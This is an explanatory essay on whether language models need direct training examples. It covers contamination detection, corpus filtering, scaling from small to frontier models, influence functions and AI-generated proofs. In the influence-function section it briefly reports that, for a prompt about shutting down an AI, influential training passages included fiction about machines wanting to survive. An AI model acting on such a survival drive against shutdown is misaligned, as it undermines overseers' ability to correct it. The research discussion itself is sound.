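Auditors can also question the trained model about things it could have learned only from leaked text. For example, Talkie's answers about the New Deal and the United Nations exposed its leaks. The method works only if the model can't guess the answers. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Three language models scored 50 to 55 per cent without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three got right without seeing them, nearly a third of the test. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the material was absent, since a model can fail to recall things its corpus covered.

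### Paraphrases and translations

Developers usually remove test questions from training text by looking for exact matches. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a typical method, which takes every 50-character string in a question that starts at the beginning of a word and computes

η = (strings that occur in the corpus) / (all strings)

A question counts as clean if η is below 20 per cent, suspicious if it is from 20 to just under 80, and dirty if it is 80 or above. If the corpus contains only a thoroughly reworded version of the question, η will be close to zero, so the question will count as clean.

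Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for passages with similar meanings. For the closest matches to each test problem, they asked a Gemini model whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test problem. In one pair of training item and test problem, both programs flatten a nested list but use different code and variable names.

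Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. All the methods together removed 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1 per cent of the MBPP duplicates.

The CodeForces figure is less secure than the MBPP figure. In a hand-checked sample, the Gemini model wrongly flagged up to 5.5 per cent of the pairs that were not duplicates. With a hundred or more matches per problem, that error rate is enough to give most problems at least one false duplicate. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, but Spiesberger and colleagues give no error rate for this recheck. For MBPP, about 40 per cent of a sample of close matches counted as duplicates, far more than false alarms could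 explain.

Researchers tested whether reworded copies of test problems in the training data raise scores. They added four reworded copies of each problem in one half of MuSR, a reasoning test, to a set of 10,000 training examples. On the other half, which had no copies in the training data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained without the copies. In a related experiment, training on text that was merely similar to the test problems made little difference.

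This supports the coverage claim, since success on new problems came from training on closely related ones. It also means a filter for test questions has to remove reworded versions of related questions. But the experiment does not show how much duplicates inflate real scores on MuSR, because Spiesberger and colleagues found none in Olmo 3's data. They took the rate of four in 10,000 from MBPP, whose exercises are so simple that programmers write similar code all the time.

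Exact matching misses other material besides duplicates. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists fragments of solutions, records of discussions, and text produced by other models. According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated into many languages, a translated test question can also pass a text-overlap check and still raise scores. The corpus's developers therefore removed matches from the English originals before translating them. This works only for translations that a developer makes, not for those already on the web.

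Paraphrases are less of a problem when the excluded material is a grammatical construction. A sentence that expresses the same idea as "a beautiful five days" without using the construction gives no direct evidence for that construction. But a model can learn a fact, a proof or a scientific theory from any wording in any language it can read, so their absence is much harder to show.

### Removing too much

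O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a strict filter damages a model in other ways. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the area of biology that the filter targets. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and guessing scores 25 on both kinds of topic question.

| Filter | Topic questions, options shown | Topic questions, each answer scored separately | Average of four general tests |
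|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with a classifier's review in the last stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the models could see the options, and nearly all of it when they scored each answer separately. The remaining advantage may come from leaked facts, related knowledge or clues in the wrong options. General ability hardly changed, and the small differences may be due to chance, since each row describes a single model.

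A filter might also remove so many exam-style documents that the model handles multiple-choice questions poorly. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 practice documents in that format. Both improved by about two points on questions about the filtered topic, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them.

The researchers then wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models could therefore follow a text on the topic and reason well enough to answer, but they lacked the facts. Other filtered-corpus experiments could use the same check. If a model fails even when the prompt supplies what the filter removed, its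 abilities may be damaged more generally, so the failure is poor evidence that it needed the missing examples.

The word list removed nearly a tenth of the documents, most of them probably harmless, and the models did almost as well without them. The EleutherAI team concludes in *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. This is reasonable for specialist facts, which a model can rarely work out from other text. It is less convincing for grammar or a concept such as consciousness, because a model without direct evidence has to rely on related sentences, which a broad filter also removes.

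Even when a filter targets factual material, the model also gets worse at neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents that scored highest for medical content, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. In their largest model, the error in predicting correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. Rathi and Radford found that stricter filters made models worse at everything they tested.

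The best way to tell leakage from damage is to train several models with increasingly strict filters. If an ability survives as the filter tightens, leakage becomes a less likely explanation. If the ability disappears only when scores on unrelated subjects also fall, the filter has probably damaged the model, and the failure is weak evidence about the effect of the missing examples. Few researchers can afford to do this with large models, since each setting requires training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000.

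## Whether results from small models carry over to frontier models

Almost all controlled-corpus experiments have used models far smaller than frontier models. Whether a result carries over depends on whether the small model passed or failed, and on how general the tested claim is.

A small model can refute a claim about next-token predictors of every size, such as the claim that none can learn a rule of grammar without seeing examples of it. A transformer with 67 million parameters got about 82 per cent of pairs right on agreement across a prepositional phrase, after a filter had removed the sentences that show it from the training data. If the filter worked, this result is a counterexample to the claim.

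A sceptic could restrict the claim to large models, but would then have to explain why a larger model should lack an ability that a small one has. A larger network can memorize more, which might reduce its need to learn rules, but large models have far less capacity per token of training text because corpora have grown much faster than models. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the 67-million-parameter transformer could store about 3.7 bits for each token of its filtered corpus, while a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text could store about 0.002.

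The small model's success shows that a model can work out the construction in "a beautiful five days" from related phrases, but not that a frontier model does so. Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 examples of the construction in 100 million tokens. At that rate, a 15-trillion-token corpus would contain about 370 million. A frontier model that uses the construction correctly may have worked it out from related phrases, or it may have learned it from some of those examples. It would pass a test either way, so passing doesn't show which explanation is right.

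Failures carry over even less. Yang and colleagues' transformer scored 54 per cent on questions like "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" after training on about 14,000 direct examples, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT cannot form such questions. Šekrst is also cautious about generalizing from a failure she found in OLMo 2. The released model described a human day when she asked for its own diary, although it could write like an AI when she asked it to play a fictional one. She notes that nobody has investigated whether a frontier assistant, which has had much more post-training, would write like an AI without being asked to.

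### The gap in computing

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well small training runs predict larger ones, uses this estimate. For talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, it gives 6 × 13 billion parameters × 260 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²² operations.

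Anthropic said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that some took well under that. The last column of the table shows how many times each run's compute would fit into 10²⁶ operations.

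| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Operations | Runs in 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Corpus Training transformer, one pass | 67 million | 65 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 135 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 17,000 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 4,900 |
| O'Brien and colleagues; Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 4,400 |
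| Olmo 3, largest version | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | about 10²⁴ | about 100 |

Since 10²⁶ operations is an upper limit, most of these Claude models were trained with at most about 5,000 times as much compute as talkie. The gap in ability is probably wider than one would expect from compute alone. Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms, which get more out of each operation, and talkie's corpus is full of misprints.

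At the efficiency of Tice and colleagues' runs, which took about 20,000 H100 hours each, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 88 million hours. That would cost $220 million at $2.50 an hour, and a matched control would double it. No university could afford this, but a model the size of Olmo 3 would cost about $2 million, which a university could afford, at least with a generous funder.

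### Obstacles other than cost

Even a researcher with $220 million would not have the corpus used to train a frontier model. IT之家 reports that developers usually keep even the amount of computing power they use secret for competitive reasons. An outsider therefore has to train a different model on a different corpus, and cannot be sure which of the many differences explains a result. Šekrst could trace denials of consciousness through OLMo 2 only because its developers had published every stage. She did not extend the work to Qwen or Llama because each model family has its own data and would need a separate study.

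Developers also train models on text written by other models. Suppose a filter removes every document about some theorem, and a model trained on text about the theorem then writes a million exercises for the new corpus. Some of the exercises may depend on the theorem without naming it, and a word list will miss these. To exclude the theorem reliably, the researcher would have to filter the corpus of the model that wrote the exercises, and perhaps the corpora of the models that helped train that one.

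Post-training raises a similar problem, and it now accounts for a large share of what models can do. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's published losses that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Open models show a milder version of this pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve over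 time, about half as fast as the best open models do.

Filtering the pretraining corpus does not filter the solutions that a model writes during reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning problems involve the excluded skill, the model may learn it by solving them, so researchers running a controlled experiment have to choose those problems as carefully as they choose the pretraining documents.

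Some abilities also appear only in large models, and nobody can say in advance at what size. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence of a "compressor", or predictor, trained on a very large corpus. It lists losses for a series of OpenAI's models, measured on text from the company's own codebase according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 40 to 47 per cent, a modest change compared with the change in what the model could do. Eliezer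 Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

If a small model trained on a filtered corpus cannot write a proof, the filter may not be the cause, since a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered corpus would also have failed.

### How well small runs predict large ones

Developers routinely choose training text for large models by trying it on small ones, and Magnusson and colleagues measured how often this works. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points. Several of the corpora were themselves removal experiments, such as versions of the Dolma corpus without code or without Reddit text.

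The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests. When the small models had 150 million parameters, it did in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

That success rate is useful, but it was measured over a relatively small increase in scale. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so training compute grows with the square of model size, and going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters takes 44 times as much compute. Going from talkie to 10²⁶ operations is an increase about a hundred times as large. The predictions were also about which of two corpora would be better overall, which is an easier question than whether an ability will appear without direct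 evidence.

How well small models predicted results varied greatly between tests. For an easy set of school science questions, runs with a hundred-thousandth of the compute already gave consistent predictions. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the only runs that gave better than trivial predictions were unfinished runs of the billion-parameter model. On three other tests, the small models' predictions were uninformative up to some threshold and then improved steadily.

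*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) interprets the same study less favourably. It concludes that small-scale rankings do not transfer reliably, because many corpora that look better at 150 million parameters are worse at 1 billion. This is consistent with the 80 per cent success rate, which means 60 wrong choices among 300 pairs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) adds that on some benchmarks models do no better than chance until they have been trained with a large amount of compute.

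A finer measurement helps with that last problem. When Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability that a small model gave to the right answer, rather than whether it chose that answer, they could predict which corpus was better more than 80 per cent of the time with 0.01 per cent of the computing. This worked for several benchmarks, including two programming tests on which such a small model would be expected to solve almost nothing. The Python experiment with vintage models counted only solved problems. Recording the probability the models gave to correct programs might reveal a trend well before the models could write such programs themselves.

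Researchers can also fit a curve through several small runs and extend it:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

Here C is the amount of compute, L is the prediction error, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are fitted to the data. A second, S-shaped curve converts L into accuracy on a test. Small mistakes in α matter when extrapolating to much more compute. With 5,000 times as much, the reducible error, L − E, shrinks to 65 per cent of its starting value if α is 0.05, and to 43 per cent if α is 0.10. The S-shaped curve is a bigger problem, because models on its flat lower end all score at chance, so one cannot tell from their scores where accuracy starts to rise. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none made better use of compute than ranking the corpora at one small model size.

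For filtered corpora, using small runs only to find the direction of a trend seems safer. A researcher can train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes and see whether the gap between them grows or shrinks, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine. How far the trend continues beyond those sizes is still a guess.

### Studying large models without retraining them

Researchers can try to find out what a frontier model learned from even if nobody can retrain it. One method is to use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given training document. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023), from Anthropic, was the first paper to apply them to a really large language model, with 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages often just shared phrases with the prompt in the smallest models, but were more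 often related to it in theme in the largest. For example, when the prompt asked an AI about being shut down, the most influential passages for the largest models included fiction about machines that want to survive.

Influence was usually spread over many passages, which is evidence against the model simply reproducing a few of them. But it could also be surprisingly sensitive to the order of phrases. A training passage that contained the same two phrases as the prompt and its completion had almost no influence if the phrases were in the opposite order.

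*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answers to the factual questions often appeared in the most influential pretraining documents, but the answers and intermediate results for the mathematical questions usually did not. The most influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, with a formula or code.

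This is some of the best evidence against the retrieval claim for models of a practical size. But it fits the coverage claim fairly well, because documents that demonstrate a procedure may well be closely similar cases. Ruis and colleagues also searched only 2.5 billion tokens, which would be less than 0.02 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, so a decisive document may lie outside the sample. The limited sample is a less plausible explanation for the contrast between the two kinds of question, because both searches used the same documents.

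In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining* (2024), Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google traced an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers through all 160 billion tokens of its training corpus, rather than a sample. The passages that most influenced an answer were often not the ones that stated the fact, and ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. The two sets of passages overlapped more in larger models. Influence scores therefore do not simply show where a model got an answer. None of these groups checked their results by retraining the large model without the influential documents, as Dai and colleagues did with their small one.

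Influence functions require the model's parameters and its training data, so outsiders can use them only on open models. A searchable corpus is a simpler tool for studying these models. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, offers a program called OLMoTrace that compares a model's answer with trillions of training tokens and, within seconds, shows the long passages they share. It can show that an answer was copied, but it misses paraphrases, so it can't show that the idea was new. Spiesberger and colleagues found many paraphrases in Olmo 3's data.

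A searchable corpus also lets researchers look for gaps that nobody made on purpose. Razeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often particular numbers occurred in the training corpus of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then gave the model arithmetic problems. In some cases it was over 70 percentage points more accurate on the most common numbers than on the rarest. If the model had properly learned multiplication, its accuracy would not depend on how often a number appeared in the corpus. The result supports the coverage claim for GPT-J, and anyone could repeat the count with a current open model.

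With closed models, the usual substitute is a test written after the training data was collected. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on about a thousand new problems written in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The strongest models of the time lost very little. A model is unlikely to have memorized the exact questions in a newer test, but a new school arithmetic problem resembles thousands of old ones, so these tests provide little evidence about the coverage claim.

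Researchers can also add new facts to a trained model by fine-tuning it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) fine-tuned models, including versions of GPT-3, on invented facts such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could not then correctly answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. This looks like very rigid retrieval, and it fits Grosse and colleagues' finding about the order of phrases.

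Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between various real cities and a city known only by a number. The models could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. No training example included the city's name, so the models had to combine facts from many examples. GPT-4 was generally better at such tasks than GPT-3.5, though neither was reliable.

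Fine-tuning on invented facts is probably the best of these substitutes for testing retrieval, because the researcher knows the fact was absent before and can choose exactly how to introduce it. But this method doesn't control for skills learned earlier. The models had already been trained on a great deal of geography, and perhaps on many puzzles about finding a place from its distances to others.

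### Theorems that nobody had proved

In autumn 2026, AI systems supplied a kind of evidence that filtering a corpus could not have produced. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. For 42 per cent, the proof has a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days.

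One of the checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line. The model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, where mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis itself. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) notes that Lean can verify this proof, although human experts do not yet understand it.

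Researchers did not need to filter these proofs out of the training data, because nobody had written them yet. This is harder to be sure of for obscure problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had found published solutions that the person who maintains the list of problems did not know about. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very unlikely to have been overlooked. The retrieval claim is false for proofs like that one, and here the evidence comes from frontier models.

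Luck is also a poor explanation. A long proof that passes Lean has to be right at every step, so a model can't guess it the way it might guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. For the same reason, it matters little that OpenAI published 372 successes out of 4,000 attempts. The typical result didn't come from trying everything, either. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, and Leech and colleagues put the average at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The zeta function result was an exception and probably took much more.

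A smaller case comes from history. Humphries, a historian, had spent many hours trying to find out who drew an anonymous sketchbook of a journey from Montreal in 1808. He gave the problem to GPT-6.2 Astra, which had access to public sources. In 22 minutes it proposed an artist and predicted that a little-known document in a paper archive would confirm the answer, which it did. The model could not have copied the conclusion, because nobody had reached it before. Unlike with the theorems, it also made a prediction before the evidence came in. This is only one case, though, and Humphries reports it because it worked.

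Defenders of the coverage claim can accept all of this and reply that the proofs were new but the techniques were in the training data, and that the model succeeded where a known technique happened to fit. There is evidence for this. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that the solutions to two of the problems use a trick of his, which replaces a geometric object with one from ergodic theory.

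Sauer himself draws a different conclusion, calling the solutions "deeply creative" and saying the two problems could hardly be farther apart. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise writes of the "clever new ideas" in the papers. A mathematician quoted in The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) says that a human who had done this would instantly win a Fields Medal. Mathematicians give prizes for applying a known method where nobody had thought to use it. If that counts as coverage, then much of the best human work is covered too, and the word "only" adds nothing to "only pattern matching".

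The claim about techniques can still be tested if its defenders say beforehand what counts as a known technique that fits. OpenAI's 4,000 problems would be a good place to start. Experts who had not seen the solutions could rate how close each problem is to the nearest published argument, and separately how hard it is, judging by things like how many people have tried it. The coverage claim predicts that among equally hard problems, the model solved mostly the close ones, and that its success rate falls towards zero as the distance grows. If it solved distant problems nearly as often, that would be evidence against the claim. The test requires a list of the model's failures as well as its successes, but no new training run.

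A removal experiment would be more direct. Someone could train one model without the papers that use Sauer's trick and a control without an equal number of unrelated geometry papers, then give both the two problems. If only the control solved them, the trick must have come from those papers. If the filtered model also solved them, by reinventing the trick or finding another route, it did not need the closest known technique. A defender could reply that the ingredients of the trick were still available in ergodic theory. But that reply would make "known technique" mean any mathematics from which a proof can be built, so every proof would count as built from known techniques.

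### Whether a frontier-scale test is possible

A developer could run that experiment with a frontier model by removing some narrow material from the corpus for the next model it already plans to train. This would take almost no extra computing and make no noticeable difference to the product, so it is a good answer to the obvious objections about money and secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole area of biology from a smaller model's corpus and found hardly any change in general ability.

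The same run could include a control. The developer could list 200 comparable targets, such as minor theorems, rare grammatical constructions or the rules of forgotten card games, and filter a random 100 of them out of the corpus. If the finished model then passed tests on 80 per cent of the targets left in and 60 per cent of those taken out, the 20-point difference would be more than three times its standard error. That difference would measure how much direct evidence contributes in a frontier model, and the 60 per cent would measure how much the model can do without it, provided the filter worked. An outside auditor could hold the list and check the filter, so the developer would not have to publish the corpus.

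Better algorithms strengthen this case. They have increased what a model can do with a given amount of computing, so a $2 million training run may soon match a recent frontier model. Universities could then repeat the experiment on an open corpus, including the expensive parts that a developer would not want to try on a product.

A sceptic can object that targets such as card games are too narrow to matter. People who call frontier models pattern matchers mean that the models do not really reason, plan or understand, and those abilities are not confined to a set of documents that a filter could remove. Nearly every argument, recipe, detective story and court judgment contains some reasoning. A model trained on a corpus without any would hardly learn English, and it would fail for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

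A success is also harder to interpret at larger scale. A corpus of trillions of tokens contains examples similar to almost any test item, so a defender of the coverage claim can usually find one afterward. More filtered material also leaks through as the corpus grows, and a more capable model may need fewer leaked examples. If older models wrote part of the text, they may have reintroduced material that the filter removed.

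Leakage and borrowed text are serious problems, but a developer can reduce them by choosing obscure targets and planting known examples to test the filter. Before training begins, it can also ask defenders of the coverage claim to name the relevant similar cases, and remove those too. The narrowness of these experiments is a stronger objection. Developers could run one on their next models to establish whether a frontier model needs examples of a particular rule. They could not test whether it needs examples of arguments in general, because nobody knows how to train a model that can discuss a proof without any arguments in its training data.
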